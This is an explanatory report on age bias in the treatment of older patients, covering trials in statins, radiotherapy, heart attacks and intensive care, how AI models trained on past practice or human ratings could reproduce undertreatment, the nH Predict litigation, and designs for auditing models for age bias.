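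However, the statin did not clearly help people live longer without disability. In the statin group, 637 people died, developed dementia or became persistently disabled, compared with 676 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that competing causes may partly explain this result, since 80% of the deaths were not cardiovascular. That cannot be the whole explanation, because cardiovascular deaths were equally common in both groups, at 2.4 per 1,000 people a year. Almost half of the patients stopped taking atorvastatin within five years, which probably weakened any effect. On this evidence, a statin makes sense for a fit 75-year-old who wants to avoid a heart attack, but less sense for one who would take a daily pill only to live longer or stay independent. PREVENTABLE, a trial of the same drug in people aged 75 and over, should add evidence on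 survival and independence. Its main endpoint is death, dementia and persistent disability, according to Yale Medicine's *Pragmatic Evaluation of Events And Benefits of Lipid-lowering in Older Adults (PREVENTABLE)*.

Primary Care Notebook's *SAGA/SITE study* summarizes a French trial of stopping statins in 1,180 people aged 75 and over who had taken one for at least a year and had no history of cardiovascular disease. After three years, 7.2% of those assigned to stop had died, compared with 7.9% of those assigned to continue. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 percentage points fewer deaths with stopping to 2.6 points more. AAFP's *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* adds that stopping did not improve quality of life, function or adverse events.

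SAGA/SITE does not contradict STAREE. At the rates in STAREE, a statin prevents about 1.4 events per 100 people over three years, and a trial the size of SAGA/SITE could easily miss a difference that small. Bryan Williams of the British Heart Foundation also noted the trial's modest size in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to discontinuation of statins for primary prevention*.

The case for stopping statins is stronger near the end of life. *When to Start or Stop Statins in Older Adults* (Smith, 2026), the notes to a geriatrics podcast, cites a trial in people nearing death. Those who stopped their statins did not differ significantly from those who continued in deaths within 60 days or in cardiovascular events within a year. The trial's patients resemble the frail patient in the invented example, who will not live long enough to benefit.

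Smith also reports that more than 93% of Americans aged 70 to 79 meet a 2026 guideline's criteria for a preventive statin. Estimated cardiovascular risk rises steeply with age, so almost everyone eventually crosses a fixed risk threshold. A doctor or program that applied the threshold mechanically would recommend the drug to nearly everyone in this age group, including people with only months to live. But under the guideline, doctors should weigh risks and benefits individually for patients over 75, according to The Medical Letter.

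### When more treatment added little

Radiotherapy for early breast cancer illustrates another reason to give less treatment. *Lumpectomy Plus Tamoxifen With or Without Irradiation in Women* (Hughes, Schnaper and colleagues, 2013) reports the long-term results of CALGB 9343, the trial behind the age cutoff of 70 in American guidelines. The trial enrolled 636 women aged 70 and over, nearly all with small tumors that had estrogen receptors. After a lumpectomy, all were to take tamoxifen, which blocks estrogen's effect on the tumor, and half also had radiotherapy.

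Ten years later, the cancer had returned in or near the breast in about 10% of the women who did not have radiotherapy and 2% of those who did. Survival was almost the same, at 66% and 67%. Of the 334 women who had died by the final analysis, only 21 had died of breast cancer. Radiotherapy greatly reduced the relative risk of recurrence, but that risk was already small and recurrence was seldom fatal. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in survival.

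The researchers had expected many of the women to die of other causes before a tumor could return, but median survival was 12 years and recurrence still stayed low. Hughes and colleagues credit the biology of the tumors, which tend to be more sensitive to hormones in older women. Trials in younger women support this explanation. *Optimal adjuvant therapy in older (≥70 years of age) women* lists a Canadian trial that enrolled women from the age of 50. Cancer returned locally in 7.7% of those who had only hormone-blocking drugs and 0.6% of those who also had radiotherapy, and survival again hardly differed.

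An age of 70 was therefore a rough marker for a low-risk tumor. *Optimizing Adjuvant Treatment Recommendations for Older Women with Biologically Favorable Breast Cancer* explains that patients with a higher risk of recurrence gain more from radiotherapy. This makes the cutoff a poor guide for high-risk tumors, but American doctors seem to have extended it to them.

The evidence on heart attacks is more mixed. *Invasive treatment strategy for older patients with myocardial infarction* (Kunadian, Mossop and colleagues, 2024) reports on SENIOR-RITA, a British trial of 1,518 patients aged 75 and over who had had a type of heart attack in which the artery is usually only partly blocked. Their median age was 82, and 32% were frail. Doctors gave all of them standard drugs and also sent half for an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, followed by a stent or bypass where that seemed suitable.

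Over a median of 4.1 years, 25.6% of the invasive group and 26.3% of the drugs-only group died of cardiovascular causes or had another, non-fatal heart attack (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.77 to 1.14). Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the invasive group (11.7% compared with 15.0%), while cardiovascular deaths were slightly more common (15.8% compared with 14.2%), a difference that could easily be chance. After one year, fewer patients in the invasive group had had either event (12.8% compared with 16.8%), but this difference had disappeared by five years.

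Procedures caused complications in fewer than 1% of patients, so doctors who avoid procedures in frail people for fear of complications probably overestimate the danger. Patients in the drugs-only group could also have a procedure later if they got worse, and 13.7% did. The trial therefore compared routine procedures with procedures done when needed, and a patient who badly wants to avoid a second heart attack could still sensibly choose the routine approach.

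The American College of Cardiology's summary *Older Patients With Non–ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction Randomized Interventional Treatment* (2024) recommends routine invasive care for patients under 75 and individual decisions for those 75 and older. That boundary matches the trial's minimum age for entry. Nothing in the results suggests that the procedure's value changes at 75, so the advice could become an arbitrary cutoff, as happened with radiotherapy at 70.

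Intensive care is the clearest case where a blanket policy of more treatment did not help. Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality*, studied 3,037 critically ill French patients aged 75 and over. None had cancer, and all had reasonably good function and nutrition before they fell ill. Doctors at some hospitals recommended intensive care for every such patient, while doctors at the others decided as usual. ECRI's *Initiative to Increase ICU Use among Older Adults Succeeds* (2017) reports that the policy increased admissions but had no effect on mortality, function or quality of life at six months.

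Because these patients had been in fair health, frailty is unlikely to explain the result. Doctors who decided as usual still admitted some patients, presumably those they thought most likely to benefit, so the policy mainly added people with less to gain. The result does not mean intensive care is useless after 75. ACC's *ICU Triage in the Elderly* (2017) concludes that doctors should weigh the benefits and risks for each patient.

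### Adjusting treatment to health

A geriatric assessment can help doctors do that weighing. Kowdley and colleagues cite a study of 161 older cancer patients in which the assessment significantly influenced the final treatment decision in 82% of cases. In a separate study of 460 cancer patients aged 70 and over, the best predictors of complications after surgery were fatigue, poor general condition and needing help with tasks such as shopping.

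The GAP70+ trial, which Supriya Mohile and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2021, tested whether geriatric assessment helps patients. It enrolled 718 people aged 70 and over who had incurable cancer and at least one problem on a geriatric assessment. Some oncologists received a summary of each assessment with recommendations, and the others did not. Within three months, 51% of patients whose oncologists had the summary suffered severe toxic effects, compared with 71% of the other patients. Survival was similar. Oncologists with the summary more often began with a gentler regimen because of the problems the assessment had measured, so here less treatment spared many patients harm.

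Doctors can often offer a reduced treatment instead of full treatment or none. *Fighting ageism* (Al-Dalakta, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old woman who arrived in intensive care on a ventilator because a mass in her neck had closed her airway. Her doctors leaned toward hospice care until her daughter told them that she had been living independently and enjoying her life. They then lightened her sedation and asked her what she wanted. She refused hospice care and a permanent opening in her windpipe but accepted chemotherapy for a suspected lymphoma, at a dose reduced because of her age and critical illness. The mass shrank within days, and a week later she came off the ventilator and left the hospital. Her case does not establish how often such treatment works, but it shows that a patient can nearly lose an option because nobody has asked what she wants.

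### The patients whom trials leave out

Doctors can rarely look up a trial that fits a patient like her. A review cited in *Clinical decision making in cancer care* (Tranvåg, Norheim and Ottersen, 2018) found that one trial in five excludes patients above a certain age. Almost half of the rest use criteria that can exclude older people indirectly, such as rules about other illnesses. Only one trial in six reports benefit separately by age. Cancer trials have been especially unrepresentative. Al-Dalakta and colleagues note that people aged 75 and over made up 8.3% of participants in American government-sponsored trials of four common cancers between 1996 and 2002.

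Trials designed for older people narrow the evidence gap but usually leave out the frailest. HYVET, STAREE and SAGA/SITE all excluded people with dementia. In SENIOR-RITA, by contrast, about 60% of patients had some cognitive impairment, although the pandemic made frail patients harder to recruit.

Applying the relative effect from younger or fitter patients to an older patient's baseline risk can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Tranvåg and colleagues cite a study in which cancer trials overestimated how long older Medicare patients would survive. Earlier pooled evidence on blood pressure drugs suggested a possible danger that HYVET, a larger trial, did not confirm.

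An AI model has the same gap in its evidence. Even if it learned from every published trial, it would have no result for an 88-year-old with dementia and kidney disease, because nobody has run a trial on such patients. It would have to extrapolate its recommendation from other patients, and training it on more text of the same kind would not change that.

### Can a decision ignore age?

Tranvåg and colleagues argue that doctors can hardly avoid using age in treatment decisions, at least in cancer care, though some people regard any such use as discrimination. They reviewed 347 publications, found that age affects decisions at almost every stage, and concluded that claiming to be neutral about it is "almost meaningless". Age influences how quickly patients reach a specialist, and screening programs and treatment guidelines use it as a cutoff. Older patients are more likely to have weaker kidneys,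 slower drug metabolism, other illnesses and different kinds of tumor. Programs that predict survival use age as an input. Even a doctor who never looks at the date of birth relies on evidence from trials in younger people.

They also argue that the claim does harm. Surveys they cite show that oncologists use age when they recommend treatment, although a large majority say they oppose doing so. Doctors who believe they ignore age have no reason to examine how they use it, so unjustified uses go unnoticed. Tranvåg and colleagues want doctors to be open about how they use age and to justify it.

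The review by Tranvåg and colleagues is stronger evidence that age influences decisions than that any particular use of age is justified. It did not grade the quality of the studies, and the influences it lists include slow referral and substandard treatment, which do not support using age. They accept this, and say that deciding which uses are justified is a value judgment.

Age would also have much less influence on treatment decisions if doctors measured what they now use it to estimate. A blood test, for example, is a better guide to kidney function than age is. Kowdley and colleagues cite a large series of pancreatic operations in which age alone explained less than 1% of the complications and deaths, far less than lung or heart disease did. Surgeons had presumably turned away many frail older patients, which would make age look less important than it is. Tranvåg and colleagues themselves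 expect biological markers and geriatric assessments to replace age as a stand-in for health.

Age still has some relevance after accounting for frailty. If two people have the same score on a frailty scale and one is 65 and the other 92, the younger one will probably live longer and so has more time to benefit from a slow-acting treatment. Ignoring age entirely would be a mistake, even if it were possible, because some very old patients would suffer the harms of a treatment without living long enough to benefit from it.

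But this argument only justifies allowing age to influence treatment decisions gradually, not setting a cutoff at 70 or 80. It also doesn't justify giving age the same weight however much else is known about the patient. Once an assessment shows that a woman of 82 is strong, clear-headed and free of serious illness, her age adds little to a prediction of whether she could tolerate treatment, though it still helps predict how many years she has to benefit from it.

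## How can a model learn past practice instead of best practice?

A model learns past practice when its training target, the quantity or text it has to reproduce, records what doctors did. Training then rewards the model for accurately predicting doctors' decisions, including the mistaken ones. If doctors gave a treatment to too few healthy 80-year-olds, a model that reproduces their decisions perfectly will also recommend it to too few.

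### What doctors did and what would help

Consider a program that reads a patient's details, x, and predicts whether a doctor will give a certain treatment. Its training target is the decision made for each past patient, so it estimates

P(treated | x)

This is the share of past patients with those details who got the treatment. But someone deciding about treatment needs to know the expected benefit:

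B(x) = E[outcome with treatment − outcome without treatment | x]

E stands for the average over patients with those details, and the outcome covers everything that matters to them, including side effects. The treatment is worth recommending when B(x) is above zero.

Hospital records are enough to estimate P(treated | x) but not B(x), because they show each patient's outcome either with treatment or without it, never both. To estimate B(x), researchers have to run a randomized trial or assume that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded details were alike in every other way that matters.

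P(treated | x) is a good guide to B(x) if doctors treat most of the patients who would benefit and few others. It can mislead in several situations:

- Doctors overestimate how much harm the treatment does at 80.
- Doctors apply a rule meant for other patients, as they seem to have done with radiotherapy at 70.
- Many patients decline the treatment or cannot reach a hospital that offers it.
- Doctors respond to something the records leave out, such as an unsteady walk.

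Even when a low treatment rate involves no medical error, it is a poor guide for a fit patient who wants the treatment.

A larger collection of records does not solve the problem, because it only makes the estimate of P(treated | x) more precise. The penalty used in training shows why. Suppose doctors treated 40% of a group of patients, and a model gives treatment a probability of q. The average penalty is

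−0.4 ln(q) − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.4. If the treatment would have helped 70% of the group and the model raised q to 0.7, the penalty would rise to 0.87. At a q of 0.99, it would be 2.77. Training therefore pulls the model toward what doctors did, even when a different recommendation would be better for patients.

### From 40 patients in 100 to none

Imagine 100 fit 80-year-olds whose records look the same. A treatment would help 70 of them and harm the other 30 by an equal amount. Suppose their doctors treated 40, all of whom were among the 70 who stood to benefit. The doctors still withheld the treatment from the other 30 who would have benefited.

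A model trained on these records learns that such patients have a 40% chance of treatment. Its advice then depends on how it turns that probability into an answer. If it samples, picking answers at random in proportion to their probability, it recommends treatment 40% of the time. If it always gives the most likely answer, it never recommends treatment, and so undertreats these patients more than the doctors did.

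| Who or what decides | Treated | Helped | Harmed | Helped minus harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A model that samples (average result) | 40 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| A model that gives the likeliest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rule that treats everyone | 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| An assessment that finds the 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The sampling model recommends treatment for as many people as the doctors treated, but it does less good because it picks them at random. The doctors saw something in the 40 that the records do not contain, so the model cannot identify them. Treating everyone does as much good on balance as the doctors did, but it overtreats 30 people. The best result requires new information about each patient, which a model can request but the old records cannot supply.

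Chatbots often work somewhere between sampling and always giving the likeliest answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, T. With two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the model gives that answer with probability

p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, the model in the example recommends treatment 40% of the time. This rate falls to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and 12% at 0.2, and it approaches zero as the temperature approaches zero.

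This kind of amplification widens an age gap only when the treatment rates for the two ages are on opposite sides of 50%, or close to it. In the pancreatic cancer study by Luo and colleagues, just over half of patients aged 79 received chemotherapy, and somewhat less than half of those aged 80 did. A model that learned those rates and always gave the likelier answer would recommend chemotherapy to every 79-year-old and no 80-year-old, widening the gap from five percentage points to 100. In the Yale study of breast cancer, doctors recommended radiotherapy to a large majority of women at both 69 and 70. The same kind of model would recommend it to all of them, and the gap would disappear. A model's age gap is therefore a poor measure of the gap in its training data.

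The example is simpler than a real conversation. A chatbot usually writes several paragraphs instead of answering yes or no, so a weak tendency against treatment might show up as a longer list of side effects or a mention of comfort care in the opening sentence.

### Learning age bias from careful doctors

A model can also undertreat fit older people after learning from doctors who judged every patient correctly. At the invented hospital described earlier, doctors treat 90% of fit patients and 30% of frail ones. If only a fifth of their 90-year-old patients are fit, they treat 42% of that age group overall. A model trained on records that give age and diagnosis but not frailty learns that 90-year-olds are treated 42% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will advise against treatment for every 90-year-old, including the fit ones, 90% of whom these doctors treat.

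Here the model uses age as a stand-in for frailty because the records don't describe frailty. If they did, and a user mentioned that a 90-year-old still walks to the shops, the model could give an answer closer to 90%. Leaving information such as frailty out of the training data can therefore be enough to produce age bias.

Training a model to predict survival instead of treatment does not necessarily help. Suppose that 55-year-olds and 80-year-olds with a disease are equally healthy, and that in both groups 80% survive with treatment and 40% survive without it. Doctors treat 90% of the 55-year-olds but only 40% of the 80-year-olds, so overall survival is 76% in the younger group and 56% in the older one. A model that predicts survival from age and diagnosis would correctly predict lower survival for the older group. A doctor could take that as a sign that the older patients are too weak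 to treat, even though the whole difference came from treating fewer of them.

### Where a language model could pick up the pattern

A language model is trained to predict text, which is even further removed than treatment records from what would help the patient. But some of that text recommends better care than doctors give, so the example of the 100 patients applies directly to a program trained on treatment records and only loosely to a chatbot.

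The companies behind the leading models no longer publish full lists of their training text, but older and more open projects give some idea of what is in it. The Pile, a training collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, contains web pages, books and a large archive of free medical articles. Patient records are mostly private, so web collections contain few of them. Some specialized models do learn from them. For example, University of Florida researchers trained GatorTron on notes from the university's hospitals after removing patients' identities. It is only an assumption that general chatbots have learned much from such notes.

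| Source | How it could teach a model to recommend less treatment | Do large language models learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | They record the decision, sometimes with age as the reason | Some hospital models do; for general chatbots this is an assumption |
| Case reports | They describe what doctors did for individual patients | Yes, through free medical articles |
| Guidelines with age cutoffs | A rule for one group can spread to another, and old versions stay online | Yes, where they are public; some chatbots also look them up |
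| Trial reports | They contain few results for the oldest and frailest patients | Yes, through free medical articles |
| General writing about aging | It often connects old age with decline and death | Yes, through web pages and books |
| Human ratings in post-training | Graders may prefer cautious answers for older patients | Yes, but companies publish little about the graders |

A model could learn to repeat undertreatment most directly from clinical notes. A note might read "82, not a candidate for chemotherapy" without mentioning any test of the patient's fitness. A model trained on many such notes could learn both the decision and the doctor's reason, and then give age as a sufficient explanation. But general chatbots are probably trained on few clinical notes, so they must learn about medical practice mostly from published writing, whose authors choose what to include.

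That choice can work in favor of older patients. Doctors tend to write case reports about surprising patients, such as the 87-year-old woman who left intensive care after reduced-dose chemotherapy. An old woman who was never offered chemotherapy and died a few weeks later is much less likely to appear in a journal. A model that learned mainly from case reports might therefore overestimate how well treatment works in very old people.

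The medical literature can also underrepresent an age group because of who writes it. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* (Othman, Flaharty and colleagues, 2025) explains that articles on inherited diseases concentrate on children, partly because most specialists in the field trained as pediatricians. The researchers tested whether this focus affected two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The models wrote short descriptions of a child and an adult with each of 282 conditions, and three clinicians judged whether the descriptions were correct and complete. The researchers found some statistically significant differences but no overall age bias.

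This is a useful warning against assuming that a model must have the same gaps as its sources, but it is weak evidence about the undertreatment of older patients. The study compared children with adults of any age, and it mostly tested what models knew about diseases, not whether they would recommend treatment. In 150 of the 282 conditions, neither the symptoms nor the care changes with age, so a model could describe the adult correctly by repeating what it had learned about the child.

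A model can learn an age cutoff from old guidelines even after a newer version has dropped it, as the Norwegian breast cancer guidelines did in 2013. If the training text includes both versions, training penalizes wrong predictions equally on both, although only the new one describes current advice. The model has to infer from dates and context which version applies. A model can also apply a valid cutoff to patients it wasn't meant for, as doctors can.

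General writing about aging could bias a model even if doctors did not undertreat older patients. In novels, obituaries and news stories, people in their eighties are often ill or close to death, so a model may learn to predict illness or death when a sentence is about an 82-year-old. This could make its medical advice more pessimistic.

### How ratings can magnify a mild preference

Human ratings can amplify a bias in much the same way as a low temperature. Developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies graders will prefer. In the usual method, the difference in reward between two replies is the natural logarithm of the odds that graders prefer one to the other. Developers then adjust the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its earlier behavior. If the training works perfectly, the result is

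new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior.

Suppose the model starts by recommending treatment to a certain kind of older patient 40% of the time, and 60% of graders prefer a reply that advises against treatment to one that recommends it. The odds of that preference are 1.5, so the difference in reward is about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the adjusted model recommends treatment about 1% of the time. If 60% of graders had instead preferred the reply that recommends treatment, the adjusted model would recommend it about 97% of the time.

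Real training is less exact than the formula, and graders compare whole replies, so accuracy, tone and length also affect their choices. But the example shows that a fairly small majority among graders can outweigh the pattern a model learned from its text. Graders' preferences can increase undertreatment, reverse it or replace it with overtreatment. Companies rarely publish enough about their graders for outsiders to tell which is likely.

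### When cost stood in for need

The best demonstration that a training target can carry unequal care into a model's output comes from a study of racial bias in a conventional risk score, not age bias in a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs were applied to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the program's inputs, predictions and training target, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders almost never get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

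The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care. The program's developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, which seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the middle risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

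But the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients had trouble reaching care, and that distrust or discrimination may have affected the care of others. Because of the lower spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that qualified people for the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, so the gap did not depend only on how the researchers counted illnesses. If the program had ranked equally sick people equally, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

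To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Training target | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
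| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share, but made its predictions of cost somewhat worse. The original program's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer kept the same inputs and training method, so the improvement came from the new target.

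Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each risk level, at the rates at which doctors enrolled them, would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. Doctors who review a model's scores may therefore not notice that it was trained on a bad target.

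The study does not show that a cost target would harm older patients in the same way. Older people tend to cost more, so they might get higher scores. Illness, the replacement target, would also be less suitable for them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that choosing who will benefit most requires estimating the effect of treatment, and that health systems avoid this by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. That assumption is plausible for a program of extra nursing support, but the sickest 85-year-old may need help most and still gain least from chemotherapy or major surgery. A model that advises on such treatments has to estimate benefit, so replacing cost with illness would not be enough.

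### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, it compares each new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry. The patients in the dispute had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

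Records of past stays show how long patients stayed, which can differ from the length of stay that would help them. Some patients may have left too early because their insurance ran out, while facilities may have kept others longer than necessary because they earned money for each day. An average across millions of cases cannot show which error is more common. It is also a poor guide for an unusual patient, such as someone who heals slowly but could still walk again.

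Using such an estimate as a limit can make the next estimate worse. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 20 and 30 days, an average of 20. If an insurer stops paying at 20 days and the third patient leaves then, the recorded stays become 10, 20 and 20, an average of about 17. A tool retrained on those stays would set the next limit at about 17 days, although the patients' needs had not changed. No public evidence shows that nH Predict went through this cycle.

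In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was insured, had the fractures and, after the denial, received care that it did not cover, but it denies almost everything else.

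The best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. This figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Reversals are also common throughout private Medicare. Potter reports that its insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in 2023, whether or not nH Predict was used. The 90% figure therefore suggests that many denials are reversed when reviewed, but it does not measure the tool's accuracy.

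Staff also allegedly used the tool's estimates, which reflected past practice, as targets for future stays. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, describing nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan. According to the company, nurses and therapists may approve coverage but not deny it, and a physician reviews each case individually before any denial. Even if this is accurate, the estimate could influence those physicians, as risk scores seem to have influenced the doctors Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The court has not yet decided whether the evidence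 shows that it did.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. UnitedHealth began using both naviHealth's reviewers and the nH Predict tool in July 2019, so the timing does not show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the tool rather than to new staff and policies. The figures also cover rehabilitation hospitals and other facilities where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool.

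The courts have so far ruled only on which claims may proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, explains that the surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. The company must hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs could therefore win without anyone outside the company learning whether the past stays in the database were too short.

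By late September 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the case was not yet a certified class action. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose a new schedule (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, expert reports on certification are not due until October 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

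## How can a model be tested for age bias when age is medically relevant?

Researchers can test a model for age bias by changing a patient's age and comparing the answers, but a difference shows bias only if the patient's medical situation doesn't justify it. To account for this, they can state the patient's prognosis, state how frail the patient is, compare two ages at which health barely differs, or determine the right answer independently. These designs show different things, and all of them can produce false findings because a model's answers also vary by chance and with small changes in wording. The main audits of medical models have mostly tested for bias by race, sex and income rather than age.

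### The counterfactual audit, step by step

A counterfactual audit changes one detail about a patient, keeps everything else the same and compares the model's answers. An audit of age would work like this:

1. Write a set of realistic cases, each ending in a decision, such as whether to recommend chemotherapy.
2. Make two copies of each case that differ only in the patient's age, for example 60 and 85.
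3. Send each copy to the model several times, always in a new conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next.
4. Record each reply as a decision, such as "recommends" or "does not recommend".
5. Compare the two ages case by case, and count how many answers changed in each direction.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used this method on 17 models. Each model received the same pain cases with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes), and each answer was compared with the one for a White man. Race and sex are no reason to treat the same broken leg differently, so a consistent difference would have been evidence of bias.

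Age is harder to test because, if a case says nothing else about the patient's health, changing the age from 60 to 85 also gives a sensible reader reason to expect weaker kidneys, more illness and fewer remaining years of life. A model that recommends surgery at 60 but not at 85 may be making a reasonable guess about health, giving weight to age itself, or both. The basic audit cannot show which.

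Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated the same problem with groceries. They asked a model to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. As the price went up, the simulated shopper's willingness to buy rose before it fell, whereas in a survey of 991 people it only fell. An experiment is supposed to change one thing at a time, even though prices move together in real shops, just as age and illness go together in real patients.

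### Stating that prognosis and benefit are equal

An auditor can add the missing facts to the case by stating that both patients would probably live another ten years without the disease, that the treatment gives both the same chance of a cure and the same risk of serious side effects, and that both want it. If the model still recommends treatment less often for the 85-year-old, it is giving age more weight than prognosis, risk and benefit justify, which is the definition of clinical ageism. This design tests for ageism more directly than the others.

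If the answers don't differ, the test proves much less. Gui and Toubia warn that stating a fact makes it unusually prominent in a model's decision. Young and Matthews had a similar problem in a pilot test whose cases included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models always repeated that score as their own estimate of the pain. The researchers removed the score because a copied number cannot reveal bias. A model told that two patients would benefit equally may likewise follow that hint, but give different advice to a real 85-year-old whose message doesn't include it. The case can also be hard to believe, since most 85-year-olds have fewer than ten years left.

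Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, for instance that the researcher is varying the price. That may work for simulating shoppers, but in an audit it would measure how the model behaves when told about the test, which may not be how it answers patients.

### Crossing age with frailty

Another design uses four versions of each case: a fit and a frail patient at 60, and a fit and a frail patient at 85. The descriptions should be concrete and the same at both ages. For example, the fit patient walks to the shops and manages her own money, while the frail one needs help with washing and has fallen twice this year. "Fit for her age" would not work because it means something different at 60 and at 85.

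The table shows how often two invented models recommend a treatment that helps most fit patients and harms most frail ones at either age.

| Patient | Model A, aged 60 | Model A, aged 85 | Model B, aged 60 | Model B, aged 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| Frail | 40% | 20% | 65% | 45% |

The age effect is the difference between the two ages in the same row. It is 20 percentage points for both models, whether the patient is fit or frail. The frailty effect is the difference between the rows at the same age. It is 50 points for Model A and zero for Model B, whose recommendations do not account for frailty.

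An audit that averaged the results for fit and frail patients would show no difference between these models, since both recommend treatment for 65% of 60-year-olds and 45% of 85-year-olds. But Model B is more dangerous. It fails to recommend treatment for 55% of fit 85-year-olds, compared with 30% for Model A, and recommends it for 45% of frail 85-year-olds, compared with 20% for Model A.

The age effect can also differ between rows. Suppose a third model recommends treatment to 90% of fit 60-year-olds and 50% of fit 85-year-olds, but to 20% of frail patients at both ages. The age gap is 40 percentage points for fit patients and zero for frail patients, so averaging the two rows would show a gap of only 20 points.

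This design shows whether a model uses information about frailty, and whether age still affects its recommendations once it has that information. It does not show that the remaining age effect is unjustified, because a fit 85-year-old has a shorter life expectancy than a fit 60-year-old. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing treatments with a short time to benefit, such as the blood pressure drugs that began to help people over 80 within a year.

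### Testing at 69 and 70, or 79 and 80

Threshold tests work on models much as they do on doctors, but the comparison can be more exact. Studies of doctors compare different patients who are similar on average, while an auditor can give a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's age from 79 to 80.

It is best to test several ages on each side of a threshold such as 80. Suppose a model recommends treatment 72% of the time at 78, 71% at 79, 60% at 80 and 59% at 81. The rate otherwise falls by one point a year, so about 10 of the 11 points lost between 79 and 80 are a response to the number 80 itself.

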